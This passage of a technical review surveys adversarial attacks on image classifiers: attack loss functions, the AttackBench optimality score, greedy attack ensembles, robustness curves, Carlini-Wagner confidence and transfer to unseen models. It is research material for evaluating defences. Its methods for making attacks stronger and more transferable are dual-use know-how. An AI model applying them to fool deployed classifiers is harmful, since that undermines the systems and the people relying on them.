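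Schwinn and colleagues also found that unusually small logits can make an attack fail, because the loss hardly changes between iterations. Their loss, Jitter, divides the logits by the largest absolute logit, multiplies them by a constant and applies the softmax. It then measures the Euclidean distance between the resulting probabilities and a vector that is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. Untargeted attacks mostly push images into a few classes, such as cats into dogs, so Jitter adds random noise to the probabilities to encourage the attack to try more wrong classes. On the defence where Jitter helped most, rescaling alone cut robust accuracy from 52.3% to 18.3%, and adding noise lowered it to 7.5%.

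Once the attack has succeeded, Jitter divides the loss by the norm of the perturbation, so the loss is higher for smaller perturbations as well as for stronger errors. Jitter replaces a successful adversarial example only with another successful one, so dividing by the norm never turns a success into a failure. The perturbations were 2.85 times smaller on average. Multiplying the logits does not affect Jitter, but adding a constant to them does. Adding 90 to every logit in the example reduces the scaled gap between the top two classes to a tenth, although the classifier's decisions and probabilities do not change.

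The probability margin, from Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, is the highest wrong-class probability minus the true class's probability:

loss = p_max − p_y.

Xie and colleagues relate the probability margin to the logit margin through two versions of cross-entropy. One is the usual −log p_y, and the other is log p_max, which an attacker maximises to reach the leading wrong class. Their sum is exactly the leading wrong class's logit minus the correct class's logit, because the softmax denominators cancel. The gradient of the probability margin is the sum of the gradients of these two terms, weighted by p_y and p_max respectively. The attack therefore concentrates more on the leading wrong class as that class gains probability.

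If the logits are scaled up until p_y rounds to 1, the gradient of the probability margin vanishes, as cross-entropy's does. Xie and colleagues tested the probability margin on highly ranked robust models, where this problem is less likely to matter.

| Loss | Logits (10, 4, 2, 0) | Logits (100, 40, 20, 0) | Gradient at the larger scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.003 | 0 after rounding | almost gone |
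| Wrong-class margin | −6 | −60 | ten times larger, same direction |
| DLR | −0.75 | −0.75 | unchanged |
| MIFPE | 0.60 | 0.60 | unchanged |
| Probability margin | −0.995 | −1 after rounding | almost gone |

### Which loss finds the most errors

Croce and Hein found DLR more reliable than the plain logit margin. In their ℓ∞ tests of APGD, switching from the margin to DLR lowered the average robust accuracy by about one point, to 48.5%. The margin was up to 21 points worse than DLR on individual models and never more than 5 points better. For models trained against ℓ2 attacks, the choice of loss made little difference.

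In later tests, the margin loss usually produced slightly stronger attacks than DLR. It left a lower robust accuracy on all 30 models tested by Yu and colleagues, on 28 of the 29 tested by Xie and colleagues under PGD, and on 16 of the 19 tested by Schwinn and colleagues. But on one of the other three models in that last group, DLR reduced robust accuracy to 21%, while the margin loss reduced it only to 48%. DLR therefore seems most useful as a safeguard for a few unusual networks, and it is slightly weaker on a typical robust network.

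In the tests of Yu and colleagues, cross-entropy beat the plain margin on 12 of the 30 models, including all five MNIST models, though by at most one point. It can also do much worse than the margin. On the defence of Atzmon and colleagues, attacks with cross-entropy left 79.1% accuracy, compared with 45.1% for DLR, 40.1% for the margin and 39.8% for AutoAttack.

Each newer loss beat the older ones in its own paper. Jitter gave the lowest robust accuracy on all 19 models tested, by 0.03 to 13.8 points. The probability margin loss gave the lowest on all 29 of its models, by 0.03 to 1.56 points, with the largest gains on ImageNet. Combined with the two stages of margin decomposition, it came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on every model in 3% of the time. Adding a targeted APGD attack brought robust accuracy slightly below AutoAttack's on every model, in a quarter of AutoAttack's time. The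 improved MIFPE usually came close to AutoAttack as well, but on one CIFAR-10 model it gave a robust accuracy of 47.1%, compared with AutoAttack's 39.8%, so several attacks are still needed even with a better loss.

The default loss may also explain some differences between software libraries. In Cinà and colleagues' benchmark, the original APGD code, which used cross-entropy by default, scored 36.2% for optimality on ImageNet under ℓ2 and 39.1% under ℓ∞. AdvLib's version, which used DLR by default, scored 95.9% and 97%. But Cinà and colleagues ran every attack with its default settings, so they did not isolate the effect of the loss.

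The loss may not explain the whole gap. On CIFAR-10, the same two versions of APGD scored about the same as each other under both norms. When Xie and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with DLR in APGD on 11 ImageNet models, robust accuracy changed by at most 6.3 points, and cross-entropy was the stronger loss on seven of them. But all of those models were adversarially trained, whereas Cinà and colleagues also included an ordinary network, on which cross-entropy's vanishing gradients could weaken the attack more.

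### Why a larger logit margin need not mean a larger distance

A defender can train a network to have large logit margins, but the Lipschitz bound from the first section guarantees only a distance of m(x)/L, where m(x) is the margin and L is the fastest rate at which it can change. Kanai and colleagues use this kind of bound under ℓ∞ and obtain L by adding the fastest rates at which two logits can change.

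For example, with a margin of 6 and L = 12, the guaranteed distance is 0.5. If training raises the margin to 12 but also raises L to 48, the guaranteed distance falls to 0.25. The true distances may be larger, but the bound gives no reason to expect the second network to be safer.

*Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues, 2021) found that less robust networks had larger gaps between their top two logits. It compared networks of the same type trained on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. The ordinary network had large gaps and 94.5% accuracy, but two of AutoAttack's attacks reduced its accuracy to 0%. The adversarially trained network had gaps mostly near zero, with few above 5, and kept 41.5% accuracy under the same attacks. Within that network, however, images with larger gaps were much more likely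 to withstand attack, which fits the correlations reported in the first section.

Kanai and colleagues conclude that training should increase small logit margins while keeping the logits' rates of change low. For images with small margins, they propose a training loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. They prove that, in a simplified problem, this loss eventually produces logit margins twice as large as cross-entropy does. The proof updates the logits directly, without a network or an input, so it does not cover the rate of change L. Their evidence for greater robustness comes from experiments, in which networks trained with the new loss did better under AutoAttack than those trained with ordinary adversarial training or GAIRAT.

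### A defence that scrambles the margin

Black-box attackers cannot compute gradients, but they can use the confidence scores that many online classifiers report. The Square Attack, for example, tries a random change, reads the scores and keeps the change if the true class's score has fallen relative to the others. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) disrupts this by multiplying all the logits by a new random factor at every query. The predicted class never changes, so accuracy stays the same.

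Suppose the true class leads by one logit in a two-class model. Multiplying the logits by a factor of 0.5 gives a reported confidence of 62%. The attacker then finds a change that halves the original lead to 0.5 logits, but the next factor is 10, so the reported confidence rises to 99.3% and the attacker discards a helpful change.

On a CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training, the Square Attack's success rate fell from 100% to 60% with factors between 0.5 and 10, and to 43% with factors between 0.5 and 1,000. The attacks could use an ℓ∞ perturbation budget of 0.05 and 10,000 queries per image. In a separate test, an attacker who averaged ten answers for each candidate succeeded on 43% of images against the wider range, compared with 70% to 83% against other randomised defences. The defence also made confidence scores less trustworthy, raising the average gap between stated confidence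 and actual accuracy from 2.7 to about 4.5 percentage points.

The defence leaves the decision boundary and the distances to it unchanged. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that it offers no guarantee and does little against attackers who use only the predicted label.

An attacker can also deal with a random factor without averaging. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the service returns the scaled logits. The same factor then multiplies the numerator and denominator of DLR, so it cancels, and an attacker could compute the correct DLR from a single query. If the service returns only probabilities, the differences between their logarithms equal the scaled logit gaps, so the factor cancels again. This works only if the probabilities have enough digits, and a factor in the hundreds will often make them round to 0 and 1.

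## The case for scoring across all budgets

Most of the results in the previous section are robust accuracies at a single perturbation budget, ε. An attack or defence that outperforms others at that budget might not do so at half or twice that budget. Several research groups therefore want to score attacks and defences on the whole robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against ε.

The two CIFAR-10 networks from Risse and colleagues that changed places in the first section were part of a comparison of four, each with a different robust training method. These are the robust accuracies under ℓ∞ at three values of ε within the range that published work uses:

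| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked images | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Attacked images, plus a term that increases distances | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| A term that increases ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Training on attacked images ranks first at ε = 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. Testing a few more values of ε does not remove the problem. The researchers prove that for any two separate sets of values, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers for which one classifier leads at every value in the first set and the other leads at every value in the second. Suppose classifier A has distances of 1.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 3.5 on four images, and classifier B has 0.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 2.5. A leads 100% to 75% at ε = 1, B leads 75% to 50% at ε = 2, and A leads 50% to 0% at ε = 3.

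Scoring at a single ε also encourages defences that fit only that value. If training pushes the decision boundary just past ε, robust accuracy at ε rises, but a slightly larger perturbation still succeeds. Risse and colleagues found curves for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, that changed slope near the ε used in training, which could be a sign of this. Of the 22 robustness papers they checked from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for only one ε.

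Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, plotted robust accuracy against ε for 15 attacks and 16 defences. One of the CIFAR-10 defences was TRADES, which trains a network for both accuracy and stable predictions under attack. It was more robust than ordinary adversarial training at ε = 0.05 but less robust at 0.15. Both values are well above the usual 8/255, which is about 0.03. A second set of curves keeps ε fixed and plots robust accuracy against the number of iterations or queries. If one model falls to 0% after 10 iterations and another after 100, the second takes more computation to attack, although both end at the same robust accuracy.

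Attacks can also appear much stronger or weaker depending on which point of the curve the evaluator checks. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues recombined the parts of eight known attacks into 576 variants, then measured how large a perturbation each needed to push a model's accuracy below 1%. On MNIST under ℓ2, DeepFool and FAB removed most of the accuracy with almost no perturbation but never got it below 1%, so by this measure they needed an infinite perturbation. The researchers call the measure crude. They prefer to find the lowest accuracy that any of the 576 attacks reached at each ε, which no single attack achieved at every ε, and score each attack by the area between its curve and this lowest-accuracy curve.

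The reference curve uses the best single attack at each ε, so it can show higher robust accuracy than the attacks leave when combined. Suppose one attack finds distances of 1 and 3 on two images, and another finds 3 and 1. Each attack leaves 50% robust accuracy between ε = 1 and ε = 3, so the reference curve is also at 50% there. But if an evaluator keeps the smaller distance for each image, both distances are 1, and robust accuracy falls to 0% at ε = 1.

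### How AttackBench scores an attack

AttackBench, the benchmark of Cinà and colleagues, keeps the smallest distance for each image. These best known distances give the best curve, and the score compares an attack's own curve with it:

optimality = (a·ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (a·ε₀ − area under the best curve).

Here a is the model's accuracy without any attack, and ε₀ is the smallest perturbation budget at which the best curve reaches zero. Both areas cover budgets from 0 to ε₀. An attack that never succeeds has area a·ε₀, so it scores 0.

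Suppose a model classifies four images correctly, and the best known distances are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The tested attack finds 1, 2, 4 and 6. The best curve reaches zero at ε₀ = 4. Up to that point, the area under a curve is the average of the distances, with anything above 4 counted as 4. This gives (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5 for the best curve and (1 + 2 + 4 + 4)/4 = 2.75 for the attack. The optimality is therefore (4 − 2.75)/(4 − 2.5), or about 0.83.

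The whole loss comes from the third image. On the fourth, the attack would get the same score whether it found the best known distance of 4 or failed completely, because the hardest image affects the score only by setting ε₀. But if that image's best known distance were 10 and the attack found 12, ε₀ would be 10 and the optimality would rise to 5.75/6, or 0.96, although the attack would be no better on the other three images. When a few images are much harder to attack than the rest, most attacks score close to 1, so small differences between scores matter more than they seem to.

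Cinà and colleagues took their 102 implementations from six software libraries and the attacks' original code. Their five CIFAR-10 models include an ordinary network, a certified defence and a defence that obscures its gradients. The four ImageNet models are an ordinary network and three adversarially trained ones. They used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 5,000 from ImageNet, and averaged the optimality over the models for each dataset. The AAAI 2025 version of the paper reports 815 experiments in total, but its separate counts for CIFAR-10 (510) and ImageNet (140) add up to 650.

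Each attack may use up to 2,000 queries per image. The benchmark wraps the model in code that counts every forward and backward pass and stops the attack at the limit. It also keeps the smallest successful perturbation from the whole run, whereas many implementations return only the last one. Fixed-budget attacks don't minimize the perturbation, so the benchmark searches for the smallest ε at which each of them succeeds.

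### The leaders and their weaker copies

These are the attacks with the highest optimality:

| Norm | Best on CIFAR-10 | Best on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero, 99.8% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 98.0% |
| ℓ2 | DDN and APGD, 92.9% | DDN, 98.6% |
| ℓ∞ | targeted APGD, 97.6% | targeted APGD, 99.2% |

The lead is large only under ℓ0, where the runner-up, FMN, scores 85.3% on CIFAR-10 and 87.5% on ImageNet. APGD does well under the other three norms even though it is a fixed-budget attack, but the extra search it needs can be slow. Under ℓ1 on ImageNet, it beats PDPGD by less than a point and takes three times as long. Almost all the leading attacks normalise or project the gradient so that its length does not determine the step size, and none of the winners uses a fixed step.

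No attack scores 100% under any norm. Cinà and colleagues conclude that evaluators should combine attacks and test new defences against different attacks from the ones papers normally use.

Different implementations of the same attack can score very differently. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original version of APGD scores 90.9%, and the version in the library ART scores 26%. The original starts once from a random point and ART's version starts five times, so ART's version uses up its queries before trying smaller perturbations. The previous section described a similarly large gap between two other versions of APGD, which use different losses. Foolbox's version of the Brendel–Bethge attack found errors on only 38% to 43% of CIFAR-10 images, even without a limit on the perturbation. Some versions of FAB and the Carlini–Wagner attack use two backward passes when one would be enough, because they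 compute the gradients of two logits separately.

The researchers also found five programming errors, some of which made attacks crash. But much of the spread in scores reflects the attacks' default settings, which the benchmark deliberately does not change, under a limit of 2,000 queries. ART's APGD might do much better with one start or more queries. Its low score is a reason for caution about running that code with its defaults, but it is little evidence about the algorithm.

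A high score on one set of models may not carry over to another, either. Sheatsley and colleagues found that the ten best attacks on an ordinary MNIST network under ℓ2 had a median rank of 445th out of 576 on an adversarially trained one. AttackBench averages over several kinds of models to reduce this problem, but it uses only four or five models per dataset, so one unusual model can change an attack's average considerably.

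### Building an ensemble one step at a time

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues used the optimality score to decide which attacks to combine. They start with seven minimum-norm attacks, most of which can also restart from five random points, and all of which can aim at each of the nine likeliest wrong classes. Running everything would come closest to the true distances, but at a very high cost. The researchers therefore divide a fixed number of queries among the attacks with a greedy algorithm:

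1. Start with no queries for any attack.
2. For every attack, work out how much the average optimality of the ensemble would rise if that attack had more queries.
3. Choose the increase with the largest gain per added query.
4. Repeat until the queries run out or nothing improves the score.

Suppose that 300 more queries for one attack would add 0.6 points of optimality, and 100 more for another would add 0.3. The algorithm chooses the second because it gains more per query. The gain is how much the attack improves the ensemble, which may be little even if the attack is strong on its own. For example, DDN ranks first in AttackBench under ℓ2 but gets no queries in the ℓ2 ensembles. In the largest of these ensembles, about half of the queries go to PDGD, the simpler relative of PDPGD.

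The researchers built ensembles that stop at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, so an evaluator can start with the smallest and extend the same run later. They used 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, and 1,000 images for each. They built the ensembles on 17 of the models and tested them on the other 13. Average optimality differed by less than 0.4 points between the two groups, so the ensembles were not too specialised to the models they were built on.

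AutoAttack, the standard test behind RobustBench, gives a result at only one ε. To score it on the whole curve, Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten values of ε for each model and joined the points with straight lines. Where the true curve lies below one of these lines, AutoAttack looks slightly weaker than it is. The table compares AutoAttack with the 12,000-query ensembles on the 13 held-out models. The last two columns count the models on which the ensemble was at least as strong.

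| Norm | Mean optimality, AutoAttack | Mean optimality, ensemble | Over the full curve | At the standard ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The ensemble's advantage is clearest under ℓ2. On one ImageNet model at the standard ε, it reduced robust accuracy to 15.5%, compared with 20.3% for AutoAttack. AutoAttack does better under ℓ∞ at the standard ε, the comparison most papers report. Of the 13 models in that comparison, the ensemble wins on one by 0.2 points, ties on four, and loses on eight by 0.1 to 0.9 points, or one to nine images out of 1,000.

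AutoAttack also gets these ℓ∞ results with fewer queries, because it stops attacking an image once it finds an error. On the held-out models it needed between 192 and 6,691 queries per image, compared with 12,000 for the ensemble. For an evaluator who wants only the robust accuracy at 8/255, AutoAttack is the better choice. The ensemble's queries produce the whole curve, which would take many runs of AutoAttack. Scionis and colleagues point out that they chose the ensembles for performance over the full curve, which puts the ensembles at a disadvantage at any single budget.

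More queries can only lower a measured curve. The researchers use this to save work when comparing a new defence with one they have already tested thoroughly. If the new model's curve after 4,000 queries is below the old model's after 12,000, they reject the new model without running the remaining queries. This shows that the new model would do worse against the ensemble, but not that it is less robust, since the old model's curve is also only an upper bound and a different attack might lower it further.

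### Ranking defences without choosing ε

Scionis and colleagues score defences with a similar measure, the Defence Optimality Index. For each image, they compare the distances that the ensemble found for each model and keep the largest. These distances define an imaginary model that is as robust on each image as the best real model for that image. A defence's index is the area under its curve divided by the area under the imaginary model's curve.

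Suppose model A has distances of 1 and 4 on two images, and model B has 3 and 2. The imaginary model has 3 and 4, with an area of 3.5. A and B both have an area of 2.5, so each has an index of 71%.

Since the area under a robustness curve is the mean distance, ranking models by the index is the same as ranking them by mean distance, counting the distance as 0 for images that the model gets wrong without an attack. The index removes the need to choose ε, but it has the same weakness as the mean. The two models from an earlier section, one with a distance of 0.5 on all five images and one with distances of 0.05, 0.05, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.4, would have the same index.

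The choice of norm still matters a great deal. These are the ranks of five of the 20 CIFAR-10 models according to the index:

| Model | Norm used in training | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| C16 | ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

The most robust model under ℓ∞ is in the lower half under every other norm. Even C9, which was trained against three norms at once, does poorly under ℓ∞. The ImageNet ranking is more consistent. The same five models are in the top half under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2, and four of them also lead under ℓ∞.

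Risse and colleagues show that even for linear classifiers, two curves may cross under one norm and not under another. This is because changing the norm only stretches or compresses each curve, by a factor that depends on that classifier's weights.

### How often the order reverses

Scionis and colleagues also ranked the models by AutoAttack at ten values of ε. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places.

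These counts make the models' robustness look less stable than it is. At the standard ℓ2 budget of ε = 0.5, six of the CIFAR-10 models have robust accuracies between 64.2% and 67.3%, so a change of about three points can move a model five places. Near ε = 0, the ranking mostly follows accuracy on unperturbed images. When ε is very large, nearly every model has a robust accuracy close to 0%, and the ranking depends on a few images.

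A reversal beyond the standard ε would be more worrying, because the model ranked higher on the leaderboard would then do worse against a slightly stronger attacker. Scionis and colleagues show two such pairs. The first, which they describe as the only ℓ∞ case they observed, involves the ImageNet models I3 and I1. I3 leads by 53.9% to 45.2% at 4/255, but I1 does better at larger values of ε, and their indices are almost the same (75.0% and 74.1%). In the second pair, under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, C19 leads C9 by 71.1% to 58.9% at the standard ε but has a slightly lower index.

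There may be more reversals than this. At 8/255, for example, C4 has a robust accuracy of 67.8% and C6 has 66.5%, but C6 has the higher index, so its curve must be higher than C4's somewhere below or above 8/255. The reversal that Dong and colleagues found between TRADES and ordinary adversarial training also occurs above the standard ℓ∞ value. Still, the evidence that rankings at 8/255 don't hold for larger ℓ∞ perturbations comes from only a few pairs. The case against a single ε is stronger for ℓ2 and for the smaller networks that Risse and colleagues tested.

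### What the area leaves out

An optimality score depends on the other attacks in the pool. In the four-image example, suppose a new attack finds a distance of 0.5 on the first image, where the best known distance was 1. The area under the best curve falls to 2.375, and the old attack's score drops from 0.83 to 0.77, although its results have not changed. A new attack can also change the ranking of the old ones, because it changes how much each model counts in the average. If every attack in the pool fails on an image for the same reason, all of them can score 100% while the true distance is much smaller than the best known distance.

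Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledge that their score is also relative to the attacks they considered. Scionis and colleagues' pool contains only gradient attacks, and they warn that it does not faithfully evaluate defences that obscure their gradients. Their defence index also depends on which models are in the pool. Adding a strong model lowers the other models' indices but leaves their order unchanged, because all the indices are divided by the same area. Scionis and colleagues published their set of models so that others can compare new defences with the same reference.

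The area also gives weight to perturbations that may not matter to anyone. A model's mean distance can rise just because the model becomes more robust on images that were already safe. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) found this problem in a related score. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and guarantees that the majority answer will not change within a certain radius. Researchers had been comparing methods by the average of these radii. Sun and colleagues proved that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average, and that the average is very sensitive to improvements on easy images. They then matched the best average on CIFAR-10, partly by discarding hard images during training. The existing methods they tested also raised the average while making models less robust on hard images.

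The same argument applies to mean distance. A classifier that calls every CIFAR-10 image a cat is right on 10% of the images, and no perturbation can change its answer on those, so its mean distance is infinite. Even if the evaluator capped ℓ∞ distances at 1, the largest possible change to a pixel, the mean would be 0.1, almost twice the median distance of 0.053 that Mura and colleagues measured with FMN on a CIFAR-10 model. No one would submit this classifier to a benchmark, but a training method could make a model slightly more like it without anyone noticing. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the whole distribution of a model's accuracy on noisy copies of each image instead of the average.

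An evaluator can also compute the area only up to the largest perturbation that matters. For the two models with equal mean distances, stopping at 0.5 leaves the first model's area at 0.5 and reduces the second's to 0.32. The evaluator must again choose ε, but the exact value affects the area less than it affects robust accuracy. Risse and colleagues argue for curves but accept that evaluators still need some way to tell small perturbations from large ones, especially where curves cross. Scionis and colleagues likewise advise evaluators to consider which part of the curve matters for their use, since the area does not show it.

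Sometimes the threat determines which value of ε to use. If an attacker can add at most ten keywords to a PDF file before the file becomes suspicious, the detector's operator needs to know its accuracy at ten keywords. That accuracy is also a lower bound for attackers who can add fewer keywords, because robust accuracy cannot rise as ε grows. For image models, Risse and colleagues know of no published reasons for the standard choices of ε. Where the limit is only a convention, the curve of robust accuracy against ε shows how much the result depends on it.

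### Scores that keep the margin

Optimality measures only how far an attack had to move each image. In the linear example from the first section, one attack might stop at an ℓ2 distance of 0.51, where the wrong class leads by 0.05, and another at 0.6, where the wrong class leads by 0.5. The first attack gets the higher score, although a small shift in the threshold would undo its result. Cinà and colleagues describe an attacker with two objectives, a low loss and a small norm, but rank attacks only by the norm.

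Multi-objective optimisation can keep both objectives. One perturbation dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one. The perturbations that no other dominates are the Pareto set, and their objective values form the Pareto front. Suppose three perturbations have norms of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and wrong-class margins of 0, 0.5 and 0.3. The second dominates the third because it is smaller and has a larger margin. Neither of the first two dominates the other, so both are in the Pareto set of these three. In the linear example, the front is the line of best trade-offs that the first section described.

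Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, score defences by the area under such a front, which they call the adversarial hypervolume. They run PGD at several values of ε and record the true class's lowest remaining lead at each, measured in probabilities instead of logits. They propose the score as a general measure of robustness and use it to compare leading defences. It can also show small gains from weak defences such as JPEG compression, which often all have robust accuracy close to zero. If a weak defence makes the model's confidence fall more slowly, its area is larger even though the attack still succeeds.

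Guo and colleagues set the lead to zero once it becomes negative. They say that negative values do not indicate misclassification, but by their own definition the lead is negative exactly when the input is misclassified. Their score therefore also ignores how strongly the wrong class wins. It adds information about the margin before the boundary, but that information depends on the scale of the logits. In the linear example, multiplying all the logits by ten raises the area from about 0.25 to about 0.47 without moving the boundary. The score can still compare several attacks on one model, because the logits have the same scale for all of them.

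Evolutionary attacks produce a whole front in one run. They keep a population of candidate perturbations, combine and alter them at random, and select the best, without using gradients. *Adversarial Example Generation using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization* (2020) trades off two measures of perturbation size, the number of changed pixels and the strength of the changes. It treats the model's confidence as a constraint, requiring the original class's probability to fall below 20%. For one image of a frog, the attack found solutions with 15 to more than 400 changed pixels.

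*Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization* (2021) comes closer to keeping both scores, with the true class's confidence as one objective and the ℓ2 norm as the other, but it then selects the successful image with the smallest norm and discards the rest of the front. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021) minimises the model's score for the correct answer, the size of the change and a third objective, the violation of rules the data must obey, such as that a total must equal the sum of its parts. *MOS-Attack* (2025) also uses a Pareto set, but its objectives are several loss functions that all measure misclassification, so it does not trade margin against size.

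A simpler method adds the two objectives with weights, but it can miss parts of the front. Suppose perturbations of size 1, 2 and 3 fool a model on 10%, 30% and 90% of images. An attacker who maximises w times the share of images fooled, minus the size, will never choose size 2, because it beats size 1 only if w is above 5 and beats size 3 only if w is below about 1.7. An attacker who maximises the share of images fooled with size limited to 2 will choose it.

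In *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026) look for one perturbation that fools a model on many images. One reason they give for preferring a limit on its size is that once the noise is faint enough, making it fainter gains the attacker nothing. They also cite an earlier comparison between a Pareto search and a search with a limit. They report in the introduction that the search with a limit did better, but later they report the opposite, so the comparison is poor support for either approach.

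Their own attack still tries to reduce perturbation size by penalising perturbations above a limit and lowering that limit over the run, much as FMN shrinks its radius. A single perturbation from this attack cut the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 76.1% to 30.9%. The attack counts only how many images the model misclassifies, so its result does not show the margin by which the wrong classes win.

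## What a larger margin costs and what it buys

A larger margin for the wrong class requires a larger perturbation. Researchers expect the resulting adversarial example to fool other models more often, to get past defences that look for attacks, and to survive noise or compression. These gains could come from the margin or only from the extra perturbation. An experiment can separate the two only if it holds the perturbation size fixed.

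### The price of κ

The attack of Carlini and Wagner controls this trade-off through the confidence parameter κ, the lead in logits that the target class must reach. With κ included, the loss for a target class t is

h(x′) = max( max f_j(x′) − f_t(x′), −κ ), where the inner maximum is over all classes j other than t.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the perturbation needed is

size = (m(x) + κ) / dual norm of the weights.

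In the linear example from the first section, the logit margin was 2.5 and fell by 5 per unit of ℓ2 distance. With κ = 0, the attack needs a perturbation of 0.5, and with κ = 5 it needs (2.5 + 5)/5 = 1.5. Multiplying the logits by ten reduces the perturbation needed at κ = 5 to (25 + 5)/50 = 0.6.

| κ | Perturbation, original logits | Perturbation, logits multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
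| 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 10.5 | 1.5 |

The two models make the same decision on every input, but a κ of 5 triples the perturbation on one and adds 20% on the other, so values of κ are not comparable across models. Dividing κ by the dual norm gives a comparable quantity, the distance the attack has to go past the boundary. For κ = 5, this distance is 1.0 on the first model and 0.1 on the second.

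The table ignores the permitted range of the input. If both values must stay between 0 and 1, the lowest margin the attacker can reach with the original logits is −3, at (0, 0). Any κ above 3 then makes the attack fail, even though the model is as easy to fool as before.

Something similar may have happened in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, where Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) attacked a network that rates, from 0 to 3, how clearly a CT scan shows a small object. The success rate of the Carlini–Wagner attack hardly changed as κ rose to about 0.5, then dropped sharply. They explain the flat stretch by saying that the examples already had a larger lead than a small κ required, and the drop by saying that the attack could not produce a large enough lead beyond 0.5.

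If so, either the perturbations at low κ were larger than necessary or the lead jumps as soon as the class changes. Otherwise, a perfect attack with κ = 0 would stop with almost no lead. The researchers convert the network's single output, a number between 0 and 1, into four stand-in logits, so the range of possible leads may also be narrow. They chose κ = 0.01, at which the attack on the ratings succeeded in 52% of cases. A drop in success at high κ is poor evidence of robustness, since the attack may have fooled the model without reaching the required lead.

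### Transfer to other models

An attacker without access to a model can attack a substitute, called a surrogate, and hope the result transfers, meaning it also fools the target. Suppose the surrogate is the linear example with its original logits. Along the attack direction, the target's margin starts at 3 and falls by 4 per unit, so its boundary is at 0.75. With κ = 0, the perturbation is 0.5, which leaves the target with a margin of 1, so the attack fails. With κ slightly above 1.25, the perturbation exceeds 0.75 and the attack succeeds.

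Carlini and Wagner tested this on two MNIST networks, each trained on half of the training images. They raised κ from 0 to 40 on the first network and counted how many of the examples also fooled the second. The transfer rate rose roughly linearly until κ was about 20, then levelled off near 100%. When the second network used defensive distillation, which makes logits about 80 times larger, the rate reached 100% only at κ = 40. The larger logits cannot directly explain this difference, because κ applies to the first network, which had no defence.

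They recommend checking that high-confidence examples made on an undefended model fail to transfer to any newly defended one. The test needs no gradients from the defended model, so it can also expose a defence that only blocks gradients. However, it does not separate the effect of margin from that of size, because the attack had no perturbation budget and every increase in κ also allowed a larger perturbation.

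A linear approximation suggests that size and direction do the work. If an attack moves a distance ε along the surrogate's gradient, the target's margin falls by about

ε × length of the target's gradient × cosine of the angle between the two gradients.

In the example above, the fall of 4 per unit is the length of the target gradient, 5, multiplied by the cosine, 0.8. The surrogate's margin does not appear in the formula. Multiplying the surrogate's logits by ten would make the same image's margin on the surrogate ten times larger without affecting the target.

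Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive a bound on transfer from the same approximation. They identify three factors: the size of the target's gradients, how well the surrogate's gradients align with them, and how much the surrogate's loss varies with its training data. The third factor tends to make simple surrogates better than complex ones. A complex model can have an irregular loss, and an attack may settle on a peak that would not exist if the same kind of model were trained on different data. The resulting example has a high loss on the surrogate but little effect on other models. They tested the analysis on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, with models ranging from logistic regression to deep networks.

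They still use maximum-confidence attacks, because they consider it widely acknowledged that such attacks transfer better. To illustrate the idea, they compare a minimum-distance example with a maximum-confidence one at the edge of the perturbation budget, and they note that the second requires more modification. This is a convincing argument for using the whole perturbation budget, but it does not show that a larger margin helps when two perturbations are the same size.

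Better evidence on that question comes from targeted transfer, where the second model must choose the particular wrong class that the attacker wants. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, attacked 1,000 ImageNet-style images and limited every change to 16 of the 256 brightness levels. With cross-entropy, the target class's lead soon stopped growing, at around 10 logits. The researchers kept it growing by dividing the logits by a constant T inside the loss. They also tested the logit loss, which simply raises the target class's logit. These are the targeted transfer rates from a ResNet-50 surrogate:

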